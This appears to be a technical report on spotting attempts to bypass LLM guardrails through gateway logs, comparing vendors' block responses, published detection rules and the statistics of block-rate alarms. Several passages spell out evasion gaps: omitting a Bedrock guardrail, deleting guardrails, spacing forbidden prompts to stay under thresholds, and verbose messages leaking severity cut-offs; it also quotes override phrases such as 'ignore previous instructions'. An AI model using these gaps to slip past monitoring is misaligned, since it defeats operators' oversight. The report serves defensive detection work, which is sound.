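# Detecting attempts to bypass LLM guardrails from spikes in blocked requests and bursts of failed authentication

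## What a gateway records when it blocks a prompt or rejects a key

An LLM gateway is a server that sits between applications and the language models they use. In *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, Soto calls it a chokepoint because every model request passes through it. An organisation can therefore check credentials, cap spending, filter content and keep logs there instead of in each application. The filters, called guardrails, are software outside the model that inspects a prompt or a response and can block it, redact part of it or just flag it.

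Security teams check the gateway's logs for signs that people are trying to get past the guardrails. One sign is a rise in the block rate, the share of inspected requests that the guardrails block. This points to an attack on the content filter, because attackers usually cannot see the filter's rules and have to try different wordings, triggering blocks until one passes. Another sign is a burst of failed authentications, which are requests the gateway rejects because their key is missing, invalid, expired or revoked. This points to an attack on access to the service, because someone testing stolen or guessed keys triggers rejections until one works. The order in which a gateway handles a request keeps the two signs separate.

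### The path of one request

When a customer types a question into a company's chatbot, the chatbot's server sends the prompt and a key to the gateway. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, looks for the key in a cache and then in its database. If the key is invalid, the gateway returns HTTP status 401 and stops processing the request, according to Intel's description of a LiteLLM deployment. The log entry for that request can't include a guardrail verdict, because no guardrail has checked the prompt.

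A gateway can reject a request even when the key is valid. LiteLLM gives each user, team or project a "virtual key" with its own permitted models, budget and rate limits. A request for a model outside the permitted set is an authorization failure, usually returned as a 403. LiteLLM applies rate limits to the whole server, the key, the user and the team, and a caller who exceeds one normally gets a 429.

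A guardrail reads the text only after that. In Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, the gateway sends the request body to Microsoft's moderation service and forwards the prompt to the model only if the service allows it. The gateway checks the model's response with the same service before returning it. For anyone looking for a bypass, a blocked response is more worrying than a blocked prompt, because the prompt has already passed the input check and the model has already answered it. The gateway writes its log entry after these checks.

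A request with a bad key cannot bypass the guardrail because it never reaches it. A customer or employee with a working key can probe the guardrail repeatedly without producing a 401. A burst of failed authentications is therefore at most indirect evidence of a guardrail bypass. Someone may be trying to gain access, possibly for reasons unrelated to forbidden content.

Someone with stolen credentials may be able to bypass a guardrail by leaving it out of the request, in which case the log shows no block. On Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the caller names the guardrail and its version in each request, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. A thief could therefore omit the guardrail unless an administrator has made it compulsory. CrowdStrike's *LiteLLM AI Gateway Collector*, the manual for a guardrail that plugs into LiteLLM,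 describes a similar gap. That guardrail covers all requests by default only if the administrator turns on a setting that is initially off.

### Why one block looks different in each product

Most gateways return HTTP 401 for a bad key, but the status for a blocked prompt varies by vendor because HTTP has no standard code for requests stopped by a content filter.

Secrecy is one reason for the differences. Kong can reject a prompt in three ways. By default it returns a 400 with a short message, and in "stealth" mode it returns a bare 403. Kong recommends these two for clients outside the organisation. In "verbose" mode it names the policy and the reason. Kong's example reports violence at severity 4 against a threshold of 2, from which an attacker could learn roughly how far to tone the prompt down.

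Other vendors designed their block responses for the application. Portkey's *Guardrails* describes two non-standard status codes, 446 for a denied request and 246 for a request that failed a check but went through anyway, so that the gateway can respond to either by retrying or switching models. WSO2 also uses 446. AWS instead returns an ordinary response containing text that the administrator wrote in advance, which a chatbot can display like any other answer.

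More variants appear in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*, LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, and the documentation for MLflow and Microsoft's API Management gateway. *Content filtering* covers the filter built into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

| Product | What the caller receives after a block | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Kong, default mode | 400 with a block message | A malformed request |
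| Kong, stealth mode | 403, "request forbidden" | A permission failure |
| Portkey, denial switched on | 446 | No standard error |
| AWS | Ordinary response, stop reason `guardrail_intervened` | A successful answer |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | 400 for a prompt; 200 with finish reason `content_filter` for a response | A malformed request; a successful answer |
| Microsoft, API Management | 403 | A permission failure |
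| Cloudflare | Error code 2016 for a prompt, 2017 for a response | No standard error |
| MLflow | 400, `INVALID_PARAMETER_VALUE` | A malformed request |
| LiteLLM, custom guardrail example | 500 | A server fault |

API Management returns a 403 when it blocks a prompt for its content or when a prompt is too long for it to check, so counting every 403 as a permission failure gives too high a total. AWS's blocks don't appear as HTTP errors, so a count of those errors will miss them. Where the product logs the guardrail's decision, using that is safer than relying on the status code.

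LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* separates the guardrail's decision from the status of the model call and gives it five possible values: the guardrail ran and found nothing, flagged the content but let it through, intervened, failed to respond, or did not run. "Intervened" is still ambiguous because it covers both modified and blocked content. AWS's stop reason is ambiguous in the same way, since it is identical whether the filter blocks an answer or only masks a name or an email address and lets the answer through. Telling the two apart requires a detailed trace, which contains the unmasked personal data, so AWS advises against logging it alongside ordinary responses.

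According to Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference*, policies populate a shared log object called `guardrail_triggered` even when the administrator has set them to detect without blocking, while two of Kong's prompt-guard policies never populate it. Counting these objects therefore does not give the number of blocked requests.

### Blocks, refusals and provider errors

A filter makes the decision to block a prompt, whereas a refusal is text the model writes itself, such as "I can't help with that", and the gateway treats it as a normal answer. In LiteLLM's log, both the model call and the guardrail would show success. Someone whose prompts pass the filter but are refused by the model can therefore keep trying for hours without raising the block rate. To find refusals, an analyst has to examine the responses. *LLM guardrails*, by Sobolik and George, describes evaluators at the monitoring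 company Datadog that run over stored requests and attach labels such as "Failure to Answer", which an analyst can combine with a label for suspected prompt injection (text meant to make the model disregard its instructions). The "Failure to Answer" label would presumably also catch answers that were merely unhelpful.

Portkey lists 408, 412 and 429 as codes that either the gateway or the provider (the company that runs the model) can produce, whereas 446 comes only from the gateway. A 401 can also have several sources. A provider can return it when the gateway's own account key has expired, and so can an external guardrail service. OneTrust's *Error Reference*, for example, gives 401 for a missing or expired token at its classification service. In neither case has a caller sent a bad key to the gateway. Kong logs whether the gateway or the upstream service generated the response, along with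 the upstream status code, which helps identify the source.

The categories overlap when the provider runs its own filter. *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a post on a Microsoft help forum, reports a 400 error with the code `content_filter` after a routine product search in a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. A company gateway between that system and the provider would have recorded an upstream error, even though a guardrail had blocked the request. It makes sense to count such errors as provider guardrail blocks, separately from malformed requests and the gateway's own decisions.

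### The fields that both signals need

Block rates and counts of failed authentications are both measured for a group of callers over a period. Soto lists the user, the model, the policy and its version, and the decision among the things security teams need from gateway logs. The following set adds the time, the source address and a total.

| Field | What it is for | Where LiteLLM keeps it |
|---|---|---|
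| Time | Placing events in a window | `startTime` |
| Key or user | Grouping requests by caller | `user_api_key_hash`, `user_api_key_user_id` |
| Source address | Grouping requests that carry no valid key | `requester_ip_address` |
| Model | Separating services with different traffic | `model` |
| Guardrail and policy version | Telling a changed filter from changed behaviour | `guardrail_name`; no separate version field |
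| Decision | Counting blocks and rejections | `guardrail_status`, `error_code` |
| Total requests | The denominator of the block rate | A count of entries in which a guardrail ran |

Kong logs the version of an AWS guardrail. AWS callers choose a version with each request, so two applications can run under different rules at the same time, and a jump in blocks may only mean that one of them has moved to a stricter version.

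Alert screens tend to omit the total number of requests. Cloudflare logs every request, including those that pass, but LLM Gateway's *Security Events* describes a list of violations, each with a time, a rule name, a category, an action and the matched text. Forty violations on that list could come from 400 requests or 40,000, and none of the five columns identifies the caller.

A guardrail does not inspect every request that reaches the gateway. MuleSoft's gateway, for example, does not moderate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece. Suppose 10,000 responses pass in an hour, 7,000 of them streamed, and the guardrail blocks 30. The block rate is 1% of the 3,000 responses it inspected, but dividing by all 10,000 would give 0.3%. If an application then turns streaming off, output blocks will probably rise even though users are behaving the same way. When Azure OpenAI's filter is down,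 the service completes the request unfiltered and attaches an error message. Such requests belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the block rate. CrowdStrike's collector sends one event for the prompt and another for the response, so counting events can give twice the number of requests.

A gateway can also inspect only part of a request. Portkey checks only the last message of a conversation, and AWS's guardrail, when the caller attaches it this way, skips the results that an application's tools return to the model. Hostile text in the unchecked parts produces no block to count.

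All this makes it hard to write one query for several gateways. *TA LLM Gateway* (Soto, 2026) offers an add-on that translates the logs of LiteLLM and another gateway, Bifrost, into common fields. Its description lists fields for model, provider, latency, token usage, cost, tool calls and retries, but not for the guardrail's decision.

### Who sent the request

CrowdStrike's collector, which passes prompts and responses from LiteLLM to CrowdStrike's monitoring product, can report a block without identifying the user. It takes the user's ID and email address from LiteLLM's authentication layer. It does not accept an identity supplied by the caller, which is sensible, since an attacker could write any name there. But if the virtual key belongs to no particular user, the collector still reports blocks and omits the user fields.

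If a chatbot serves 5,000 customers through one key, thirty blocks in ten minutes could come from one person trying thirty versions of a prompt or from thirty people who each tripped the filter once. The count per key is the same in both cases, and the source address does not help because the gateway records the address of the chatbot's server. Office staff who share one public address are also hard to tell apart. LiteLLM has optional fields for an end user and for a session, but the session field stays empty unless an administrator enables it. Administrators can also use a privacy setting that strips the key's hash, the user ID and the team ID from logs sent to several outside tools.

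Providers face this problem with their own customers. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, describes a platform where medical students upload study material through one shared account. Microsoft returned a 403 error and temporarily blocked the platform's whole resource, which affected all the students, citing behaviour that might violate its content policy. Alvarez denied any violation and had expected Microsoft to refuse only the offending request.

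Records of failed authentication contain even less information about who sent the request. In IBM's *API event record field reference*, the application's name becomes "undefined" when the client ID is missing or invalid. LiteLLM copies user and team details from the key's stored record, and an invented key has no such record. That leaves mostly the source address. It is safer to log a hash of the rejected key than the key itself, because logs can leak. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault that could put complete authorization headers in some guardrail logs, exposing working API keys in plain text to anyone with access to the monitoring system. A hash is enough for an analyst to see whether forty failures came from one key sent forty times, as a misconfigured program would send it, or from forty different keys.

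## What the published detection rules count

A detection rule is a stored query that runs over logs on a schedule and raises an alert when it finds a match. Security teams run these rules in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many sources. Companies that sell SIEMs write rules for their customers, and some publish the full query, so anyone can check what a rule counts without relying on its title. Published rules are good evidence of what vendors think is worth watching, but much weaker evidence that the rules catch attackers.

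The main examples come from Elastic, Splunk, Microsoft and Datadog. None of them gives a measured precision for these rules, meaning the share of alerts that correspond to real attacks. Elastic comes closest by tagging some rules "Noise: Low". Its *Unusual High Denied Topic Blocks Detected* (2024, last revised September 2026) has that tag but no figure to support it. Splunk reports whether its rules pass automated tests. Its *AWS Bedrock Invoke Model Access Denied* passes, which means that the search worked on a sample dataset, but this doesn't show how many harmless events the search will find in a month of a customer's real logs.

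### Elastic's fixed counts

Elastic's rules for Amazon Bedrock read the service's invocation logs, which include the guardrail's result for each model call. An administrator lists topics that the model must not discuss, and the denied-topic rule triggers an alert when the guardrail blocks a user under that policy more than five times in 60 minutes. *Unusual High Word Policy Blocks Detected* uses the same threshold for banned words, and *Unusual High Denied Sensitive Information Policy Blocks Detected* (2024) uses it for personal or confidential data. Elastic set the threshold for sensitive information in November 2024 and kept it in the September 2025 revision.

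All three rule titles begin with "Unusual High", but the queries compute no baseline and don't count the user's total requests. Six blocks trip the rule whether the user sent six prompts that hour or 60,000. If the "user" in the log is a chatbot's server serving thousands of customers, ordinary traffic could trip the rule.

Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* also has a threshold of more than five, but it counts category matches rather than prompts. Bedrock's content filter sorts harmful text into categories such as hate, insults, violence and prompt attacks, and the query adds up the counts for each category. A single prompt blocked as hateful, insulting and violent adds at least three to the total, so two such prompts are enough for an alert. Because the total combines all categories, six insults and six attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to make the model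 drop its safety rules) produce the same alert, and an analyst has to read the prompts to tell them apart.

These queries can also match a policy with another policy's action when they unpack a log entry. The current denied-topic query splits an entry into one row for every combination of policy and action. If the denied-topic policy only flagged a prompt and the word filter blocked it, one of those rows pairs the denied-topic policy with the block, and the rule counts it as a denied-topic block.

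Elastic's lowest threshold is in *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, which triggers on more than one violation by the same user, with the same model, in the same account. The query does not check whether the guardrail blocked anything, so a response in which it only masked an email address may count too. Although the rule's full title ends in "Over a Session", the query has no session field and searches 60 minutes of logs. The rule can therefore combine violations from unrelated conversations, and it misses two violations in the same conversation if they are more than 60 minutes apart. Elastic lists user misunderstandings and overly strict policies as possible causes of false alarms.

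Grouping by model creates a larger gap in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024). This rule counts AccessDenied errors, which are Bedrock's authorization failures, and alerts when one user in one account gets more than three for the same model. Elastic rates it high severity and rates its rules for blocked prompts medium. Someone who has stolen a key and wants to know which models it can access will probably try many models a few times each. Three attempts on each of ten models would produce 30 errors without an alert, while a program with the wrong model name in its settings could trigger one after four attempts.

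Callers can also bypass a guardrail by leaving it out of their Bedrock requests, which produces no blocks. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) counts calls with no guardrail attached and triggers on more than five per user. This rule gives the most direct evidence of a bypass of any Elastic Bedrock rule, provided that the organisation requires a guardrail on every call. Applications that run without one by design will trigger it constantly.

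The description of that rule refers to a one-minute window, but the query counts calls by user alone, without using the minute it assigns to each call. Six calls therefore trigger the alert whether they are spread across an hour or made within ten seconds. Elastic's website still describes the one-minute window, next to a schedule that looks back 60 minutes.

### How the schedule changes the number of alerts

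Elastic's rules for blocked prompts run every 10 minutes and search the previous 60, so the windows overlap. If a user triggers six denied-topic blocks between 9:01 and 9:04, all six runs from 9:10 to 10:00 find the same blocks. That one burst can produce six alerts unless the security team suppresses repeats, and Elastic's published denied-topic rule has no suppression setting. An analyst who sees only the alerts could think that three minutes of activity lasted an hour.

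The overlap is useful because a later run counts all six blocks together when three fall just before one window ends and three just after. If the windows met end to end, the blocks would fall into separate counts, and neither count would reach six.

A patient attacker can stay below the threshold by sending one forbidden prompt every 13 minutes, which never produces more than five blocks in any 60 minutes but allows about 110 attempts a day. The multiple-violations rule would catch this attacker on the second attempt if both went to the same model. That is the best argument for its low threshold, but the rule also raises an alert for everyone who triggers the filter twice in an hour.

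Splunk runs its rule for denied Bedrock calls once an hour, on logs from 70 to 10 minutes earlier. Each event falls into only one run, which avoids repeats but delays some alerts. The 10:00 run catches an error from 9:49, but an error from 9:51 isn't checked until 11:00, and by then a person testing stolen credentials may well have finished.

### Splunk's rules for Bedrock

Splunk publishes its rules in collections called analytic stories. The introduction to one of them, *AWS Bedrock Security*, lists spikes in guardrail blocks among the activities that the collection detects. As of July 2026, the collection had five rules, none of which measures such a spike. Three detect someone deleting a guardrail, deleting a knowledge base, or switching off invocation logging. The other two detect denied model calls and large numbers of failed attempts to list the available models.

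The deletion rules are useful because an attacker with administrator rights can delete a guardrail instead of looking for a prompt that gets past it. Blocks from that guardrail then stop, so a rule that alerts on a rise in blocks would not fire.

Splunk's rule for denied model calls searches for AccessDenied errors on Bedrock's InvokeModel operation. AWS returns this error to callers whose credentials it has accepted, so the rule doesn't count failed authentication. Splunk accordingly files it under "Valid Accounts", a technique in which an attacker uses a real account. The query has no threshold, so a single error triggers it. It groups errors by source address, user and other fields, and excludes denials that AWS logs under any other operation name. Splunk supplies the rule switched off.

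Splunk's *What's new* (2026) lists seven more Bedrock rules, released on July 8, 2026. They cover Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and are grouped in Splunk's *Suspicious AWS Bedrock Claude Activities*. The rules examine the content and length of prompts and responses, the tools the model calls and the region in which it runs, but none of them counts guardrail blocks.

One of the seven, Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection*, searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "developer mode". A strong phrase matches on its own, while weaker ones such as "act as" count only in combination. Splunk classes this as a hunting search, which an analyst runs by hand and which raises no alert, because so many harmless prompts contain the same words. Splunk advises the analyst to look for other signs, including repeated attempts by the same user after a refusal.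 Such repetition is close to the pattern a rising block rate is supposed to reveal, but the analyst has to count the attempts because the search does not.

Splunk does count guardrail events from another product, Cisco AI Defense. Splunk's *Cisco AI Defense Security Alerts by Application Name* summarises them in ten-minute blocks for each application and connection. It leaves out bursts, which a companion rule handles. The query defines a burst as at least five different events, or three repeats of one event, within a ten-minute block. The events that count are suspected prompt injections, detected code, and personal or payment-card data.

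These ten-minute blocks follow the clock, so four events at 9:58 and four more at 10:01 fall into separate blocks. Neither block reaches five, even though eight events occurred in about three minutes. The query also has no field for the end user, so it counts all of an application's customers together.

In this rule, Splunk sensibly rates a suspected prompt injection as medium severity if the guardrail blocked it and high severity if the guardrail let it through. A suspected injection that gets through is more serious for a team worried about bypasses, and a count of blocks would miss it.

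### Alerting on one attempt

According to Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, the company's security service, Defender for Cloud, raises an alert when the Prompt Shields filter blocks even one jailbreak attempt. A separate alert covers attempts that the filter detected but didn't block, either because of the customer's settings or because the filter's confidence was low. Microsoft rates both alerts as medium severity.

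An attacker can't avoid the single-event alert by going slowly, because the first attempt that Prompt Shields blocks triggers it. But every wrongful block becomes a false alarm, whereas Elastic's denied-topic rule would need six wrongful blocks of the same user's requests within an hour to raise one. The alert also covers only jailbreaks, so it would not respond to someone who keeps asking for violent content and triggers only the ordinary content filter.

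Microsoft has other alerts that compare current activity with the past. One detects request and response volumes that don't fit a resource's history, which can be a sign that someone is running up the owner's bill. Another detects changes in how callers reach a resource, such as new address ranges or a different authentication method. The second could catch a thief whose stolen key works the first time and so produces no failed authentications to count. Microsoft doesn't publish either alert's thresholds or how much history it uses, so outsiders can't check these alerts as they can Elastic's.

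### Learning what is normal

Mooney's *MCP security risks* describes an example Datadog rule for tool calls on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to databases and other tools. The rule sets a baseline from the number of tool calls a particular server typically handles and produces a signal when the number departs from it. The same rule can therefore cover a server that normally handles 10,000 calls an hour and one that handles ten, whereas a single fixed count would not work for both.

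Mooney suggests applying the same method to responses with status 401 or 500. This is the closest Datadog's example comes to a rule for bursts of failed authentication, but it has two weaknesses. First, it counts rejected credentials and server faults together. LiteLLM's example custom guardrail also returns a 500 for a blocked prompt, so on a gateway built that way, the count would mix failed authentications, blocked prompts and crashes. Second, the suggested query doesn't group by source address, so twenty bad keys from one machine look the same as one bad key from each of twenty machines.

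A computed baseline can be weak because it covers little history. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* measures responses in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It flags each caller's longest response if that response exceeds the caller's mean by more than two standard deviations. Splunk calls this a historical baseline, but on the default schedule the search reads only one hour of logs.

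The rule also includes the suspicious response in the baseline used to set the threshold. If a caller gets four responses of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, the long one raises the threshold to about 10,900 and is not flagged. With five responses or fewer in the hour, no response can exceed the threshold, however long it is. For busy callers, the rule produces false alarms instead. If response lengths followed a bell curve, a normal caller with 100 responses an hour would have at least one over the threshold in about nine hours out of ten.

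Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* flags prompts of more than 1,000 tokens that exceed the mean by one standard deviation, but it takes that mean across all callers in the hour. A lawyer who pastes in contracts every day will stand out against colleagues who ask short questions, even though the lawyer's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Alerts from the makers of gateways

Unlike SIEM vendors, which see gateway logs second-hand, LangWatch makes the LLM gateway that its alerts monitor. One alert in its *Prometheus alert rules*, "GuardrailBlockSpike", triggers when blocks average more than 10 per second over five minutes and the average stays above that level for another five. The alert counts blocked prompts and blocked responses separately but still adds all callers together.

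Ten blocks per second is 36,000 an hour, about 6,000 times the number that triggers Elastic's denied-topic rule for one user. A person typing prompts by hand could never reach that rate. The alert makes sense for finding a program stuck in a loop or a new policy that blocks far too much, and LangWatch's description mentions both. LangWatch alerts when server errors exceed 5% of total requests, but its alert for blocks doesn't account for total requests.

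OxideShield, a filtering proxy for language models, calculates a block rate by dividing blocked requests by total requests over five minutes, and recommends an alert above 25%. The rate accounts for traffic volume, but the threshold is the same for every service. If a service normally receives 1,000 requests in five minutes and blocks 10 of them, an attacker would have to add more than 320 blocked prompts in that time to push the rate above 25%.

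NeuralTrust's gateway, TrustGate, lets customers set an alert that compares the number of detected jailbreak attempts with an earlier period and triggers on a large enough increase, such as a doubling from one day to the next. Customers can also set a fixed threshold. NeuralTrust's example is 50 detections in five minutes, with a warning at 20. Of the alerts these products offer, the comparison is the closest to what security teams mean by a spike in blocks. However, it counts detections instead of their share of requests, so a doubling of traffic could trigger it, and the customer has to choose the period and the size of the increase.

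PromptGate's *Anomaly Alerts* has the most careful baseline. Every five minutes, this gateway compares an endpoint's activity with the previous seven days, using the formula

threshold = median + 3.5 × MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of past values from their own median. Because both terms are medians, one earlier attack barely shifts them. PromptGate applies the formula to requests, errors, response times and tokens, but not to guardrail blocks.

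Just adding blocks to that list wouldn't work on a quiet service. If more than half of the past five-minute periods had no blocks, the median and the MAD would both be zero. The threshold would then be zero, and a single block of any kind would trigger the alert. Microsoft's design also alerts on a single block, but only for jailbreaks.

Some vendors monitor the health of the guardrail instead. Cisco's *Ship events to Splunk*, a guide to its DefenseClaw security tool, includes alerts for an offline guardrail, a backlog of undelivered events and a spike in administrators overriding admission decisions. It includes a dashboard of guardrail verdicts but no alert on the block rate.

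The clearest rule for rejected keys is in Metis' *observability runbook*, the operating guide for a small gateway project. It triggers when the five-minute average of rejected authentications stays above 0.1 per second, or about 360 an hour, for five minutes. The rule is based on the assumption that a healthy gateway rejects almost none. It detects lasting faults better than short attacks. If the gateway rejects 40 stolen keys within one minute, the average stays above the threshold for only about four and a half minutes, so the alert never triggers.

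LangWatch has no alert for rejected keys. Its nearest equivalent triggers when the gateway finds fewer than 90% of keys in its cache for 15 minutes. A long flood of invented keys would probably trigger this alert, but LangWatch attributes low cache hit rates to restarts and to having more active keys than the cache can hold.

### Two missing rules

The table compares the rules that bear most directly on blocked prompts and failed access.

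| Rule | What it counts | Per whom | Window | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, multiple violations | Guardrail violations, blocked or not | User, model and account | 60 minutes | More than 1 |
| Elastic, denied topics | Blocks under the topic policy | User | 60 minutes | More than 5 |
| Elastic, sensitive information | Blocks under the data policy | User | 60 minutes | More than 5 |
| Elastic, content filter | Blocked categories at high confidence | User | 60 minutes | More than 5 |
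| Elastic, no guardrail | Calls without a guardrail | User | 60 minutes | More than 5 |
| Elastic, denied models | AccessDenied errors | User, model and account | Set by the schedule | More than 3 |
| Splunk, denied model calls | AccessDenied errors on InvokeModel | Source address and user, among other fields | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Splunk, Cisco AI Defense bursts | High-risk guardrail events | Application and connection | 10 minutes | 5 different events, or 3 repeats of one |
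| Microsoft, blocked jailbreak | Blocked jailbreak attempts | Model deployment | None | 1 |
| Mooney, Datadog example | Tool calls | MCP server | Not published | Departure from typical use |
| LangWatch, block spike | Blocks | Whole gateway, by direction | 5 minutes, sustained for 5 | More than 10 per second |
| OxideShield, block rate | Blocks divided by requests | Whole proxy | 5 minutes | More than 25% |
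| NeuralTrust, change alert | Detected jailbreak attempts | Chosen by the customer | Chosen by the customer | Chosen increase over an earlier period |
| Metis, failed authentication | Rejected authentications | Whole gateway | 5 minutes | More than 0.1 per second |

None of these vendors ships a rule that compares the block rate with a baseline, although OxideShield uses a block rate, NeuralTrust compares against an earlier period, and PromptGate has a baseline that one bad day can't distort. None of them ships a rule that counts failed gateway authentications per source address either. Writing one would take little work on a gateway that logs both fields, because Splunk's search for denied model calls already groups by address and Metis already counts rejected authentications. Soto says Splunk's gateway add-on can help find repeated jailbreak attempts and unusual runs of failed requests,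 but gives no query or threshold for either.

Security teams also write their own rules and seldom publish them, so some companies may well be running both. A team that relies on the published rules is mostly using fixed counts per user, and the vendors have not explained why the threshold should be one, three or five.

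## How chance and changing traffic affect a block-rate alarm

A security team needs to know how much the block rate varies when nobody is attacking before it can write a rule that compares the rate with a baseline. The rate varies even then because guardrails wrongly block some harmless requests, and the number of these blocks changes from hour to hour. The worked examples use an imaginary gateway, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

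### What makes up the block rate

Suppose that a share p of the inspected requests break the guardrail's policy and that the guardrail catches a share t of them. It also wrongly blocks a share f of the harmless requests. The block rate b is then

b = p·t + (1 − p)·f

The first term is the share of requests blocked correctly, and the second is the share blocked wrongly. Suppose p is 0.1%, t is 90% and f is 1%. Of every 10,000 requests, 10 break the policy, and the guardrail blocks nine of them. It also blocks about 100 of the 9,990 harmless requests. The block rate is 1.09%, and about 92% of the blocks are wrongful, even though the guardrail lets 99% of harmless requests through.

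If the share of forbidden requests doubles, the block rate rises by about 8%, to 1.18%. If that share stays the same and f goes from 1% to 1.5%, the block rate rises by about 46%, to 1.59%. Forbidden requests would have to become more than six times as common to have the same effect. The total block rate therefore mostly reflects how the guardrail treats harmless requests, and f can change for many ordinary reasons, such as a new version of the filter.

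Even correctly blocked requests don't all come from attackers. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot for medical advice may break its policy without trying to bypass the guardrail.

The formula also has no term for bypasses, which make up a share p·(1 − t) of requests, so the block rate can stay flat while bypasses increase. Suppose attackers double the number of forbidden requests and find wordings that halve the catch rate to 45%. The block rate stays at 1.09%, but bypasses rise from 1 to 11 per 10,000 requests.

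### How realistic the example is

A guardrail that catches 90% of forbidden requests while blocking only 1% of harmless ones would be good. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, using four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. With thresholds that allowed about 1% wrongful flags, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Most gateway guardrails read only text, so these results don't apply directly to them.

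The results for detectors that read text are mixed. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports that several caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of prompt injections when limited to 1% wrongful flags. Its test was hard because it deliberately combined very different datasets. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports that a detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%.

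With 0.1% forbidden requests, those last two results imply a block rate of 0.39% for PIGuard and 14.5% for Lakera Guard. An organisation that switched from PIGuard to Lakera Guard could see its block rate rise 37-fold with no increase in attacks. Its real traffic would differ from the benchmark, so the actual rise could be smaller or larger.

When a guardrail uses a language model as a judge, changing the judge's instructions can be enough to shift the block rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of a judge's instructions on the same set of harmless prompts and injections hidden in outside content. One version caught 11% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts, while another caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

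The rate of wrongful blocks also depends on who is using the service. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold on 200 harmless prompts from a curated dataset, aiming for 5% wrongful flags. On real users' prompts, MTK, the detector they studied most closely, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. When they reset its threshold on real users' prompts, wrongful flags returned to about 5%, but on one model the average share of attacks it caught dropped from 96.5% to 57%. A team therefore has to measure the block rate on its own traffic instead of using f from a vendor's test results as its baseline.

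### An alarm for the whole gateway

Suppose the gateway handles 10,000 requests an hour and normally blocks 1% of them. It will block 100 requests in an average hour but rarely exactly 100. If each request has the same 1% chance of a block, independent of the others, the hourly count has a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

Teams commonly set the alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 130 blocks an hour. Chance alone would push the count above 130 in roughly one hour in 600, or about once every 25 days, which most teams could tolerate.

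An attacker who adds 20 blocks in an hour raises the expected count from 100 to 120. The total then exceeds the alarm threshold of 130 only about 15% of the time. If the guardrail catches 90% of attempts, 20 blocks correspond to about 22 attempts, of which two get through.

Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, because the chance of a block isn't the same in every hour. Office workers and night-time users ask different things, and one customer's large batch of documents can change the mix for an afternoon. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. If the true block rate has a standard deviation s between hours, the variance of the count for N requests is approximately

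N·b·(1 − b) + N²·s²

If s is 0.3 percentage points, the true rate is usually between 0.7% and 1.3%. The first term of the variance is then 99 and the second is 900, so the standard deviation of the hourly count rises from 10 to about 32, and the three-sigma threshold from 130 to about 195. An attacker who adds 20 blocks an hour has less than a 1% chance of triggering the alarm in any given hour, and one who adds 90 would still usually go unnoticed.

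If the team ignores the extra variation and leaves the threshold at 130, harmless traffic will exceed it in about one hour in six, causing four false alarms a day instead of one every few weeks. The team can check for this by calculating the standard deviation of several weeks of hourly counts. If the result is 32 and the simple formula gives 10, most of the variation comes from changing traffic.

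More traffic barely lowers the block rate needed to trigger the alarm. At a million requests an hour, with a mean of 10,000 blocks, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 100 and put the threshold at a block rate of 1.03%. But the variance from the changing block rate grows with the square of the traffic, so it adds a standard deviation of 3,000. The threshold is then close to 19,000 blocks, or 1.9% of requests, compared with 1.95% at the smaller gateway.

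When traffic is low, chance has a larger effect on the block rate. At 400 requests an hour and a normal block rate of 1%, the expected count is four blocks, with a standard deviation of about two from chance alone. Eight blocks would double the rate to 2% but be only two standard deviations above the mean. At 10,000 requests an hour, the same 2% would be ten standard deviations above the mean if chance were the only source of variation. A fixed percentage threshold will therefore be too sensitive at night, when traffic is low, or too lax during the day.

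### An alarm for each key

The attacker's 20 blocks are hard to notice among the gateway's 100 because the alarm counts all callers together. Suppose the 10,000 requests come from 250 keys, each sending 40 an hour. At a 1% block rate, each key would average 0.4 blocks an hour. Twenty blocks on one key is 50 times that, so a separate alarm for each key would easily catch this attacker.

However, the team now makes 250 comparisons every hour, and each can produce a false alarm. If blocks occur independently at a constant average rate of 0.4 an hour per key, the Poisson distribution gives a key a 6.2% chance of two or more blocks in an hour. Across 250 keys, an alarm set at that level would produce about 15 false alarms an hour. The chance of three or more blocks is 0.79%, which gives about two false alarms an hour. The chance of six or more is about four in a million, which gives about one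 false alarm every 1,000 hours.

Elastic uses both "more than one" and "more than five" as thresholds, though its rules count particular kinds of violation instead of all blocks. On these figures, the first threshold would produce 360 false alarms a day, while the second would produce one every six weeks.

Blocks of harmless requests tend to come in clusters, which violates the Poisson model's assumption that they are spread evenly and independently across keys. A program may automatically resend a blocked request, turning one wrongful block into several. Some keys also belong to people whose ordinary work resembles forbidden content, such as novelists writing crime scenes, so their harmless prompts are much more likely than average to trigger the filter.

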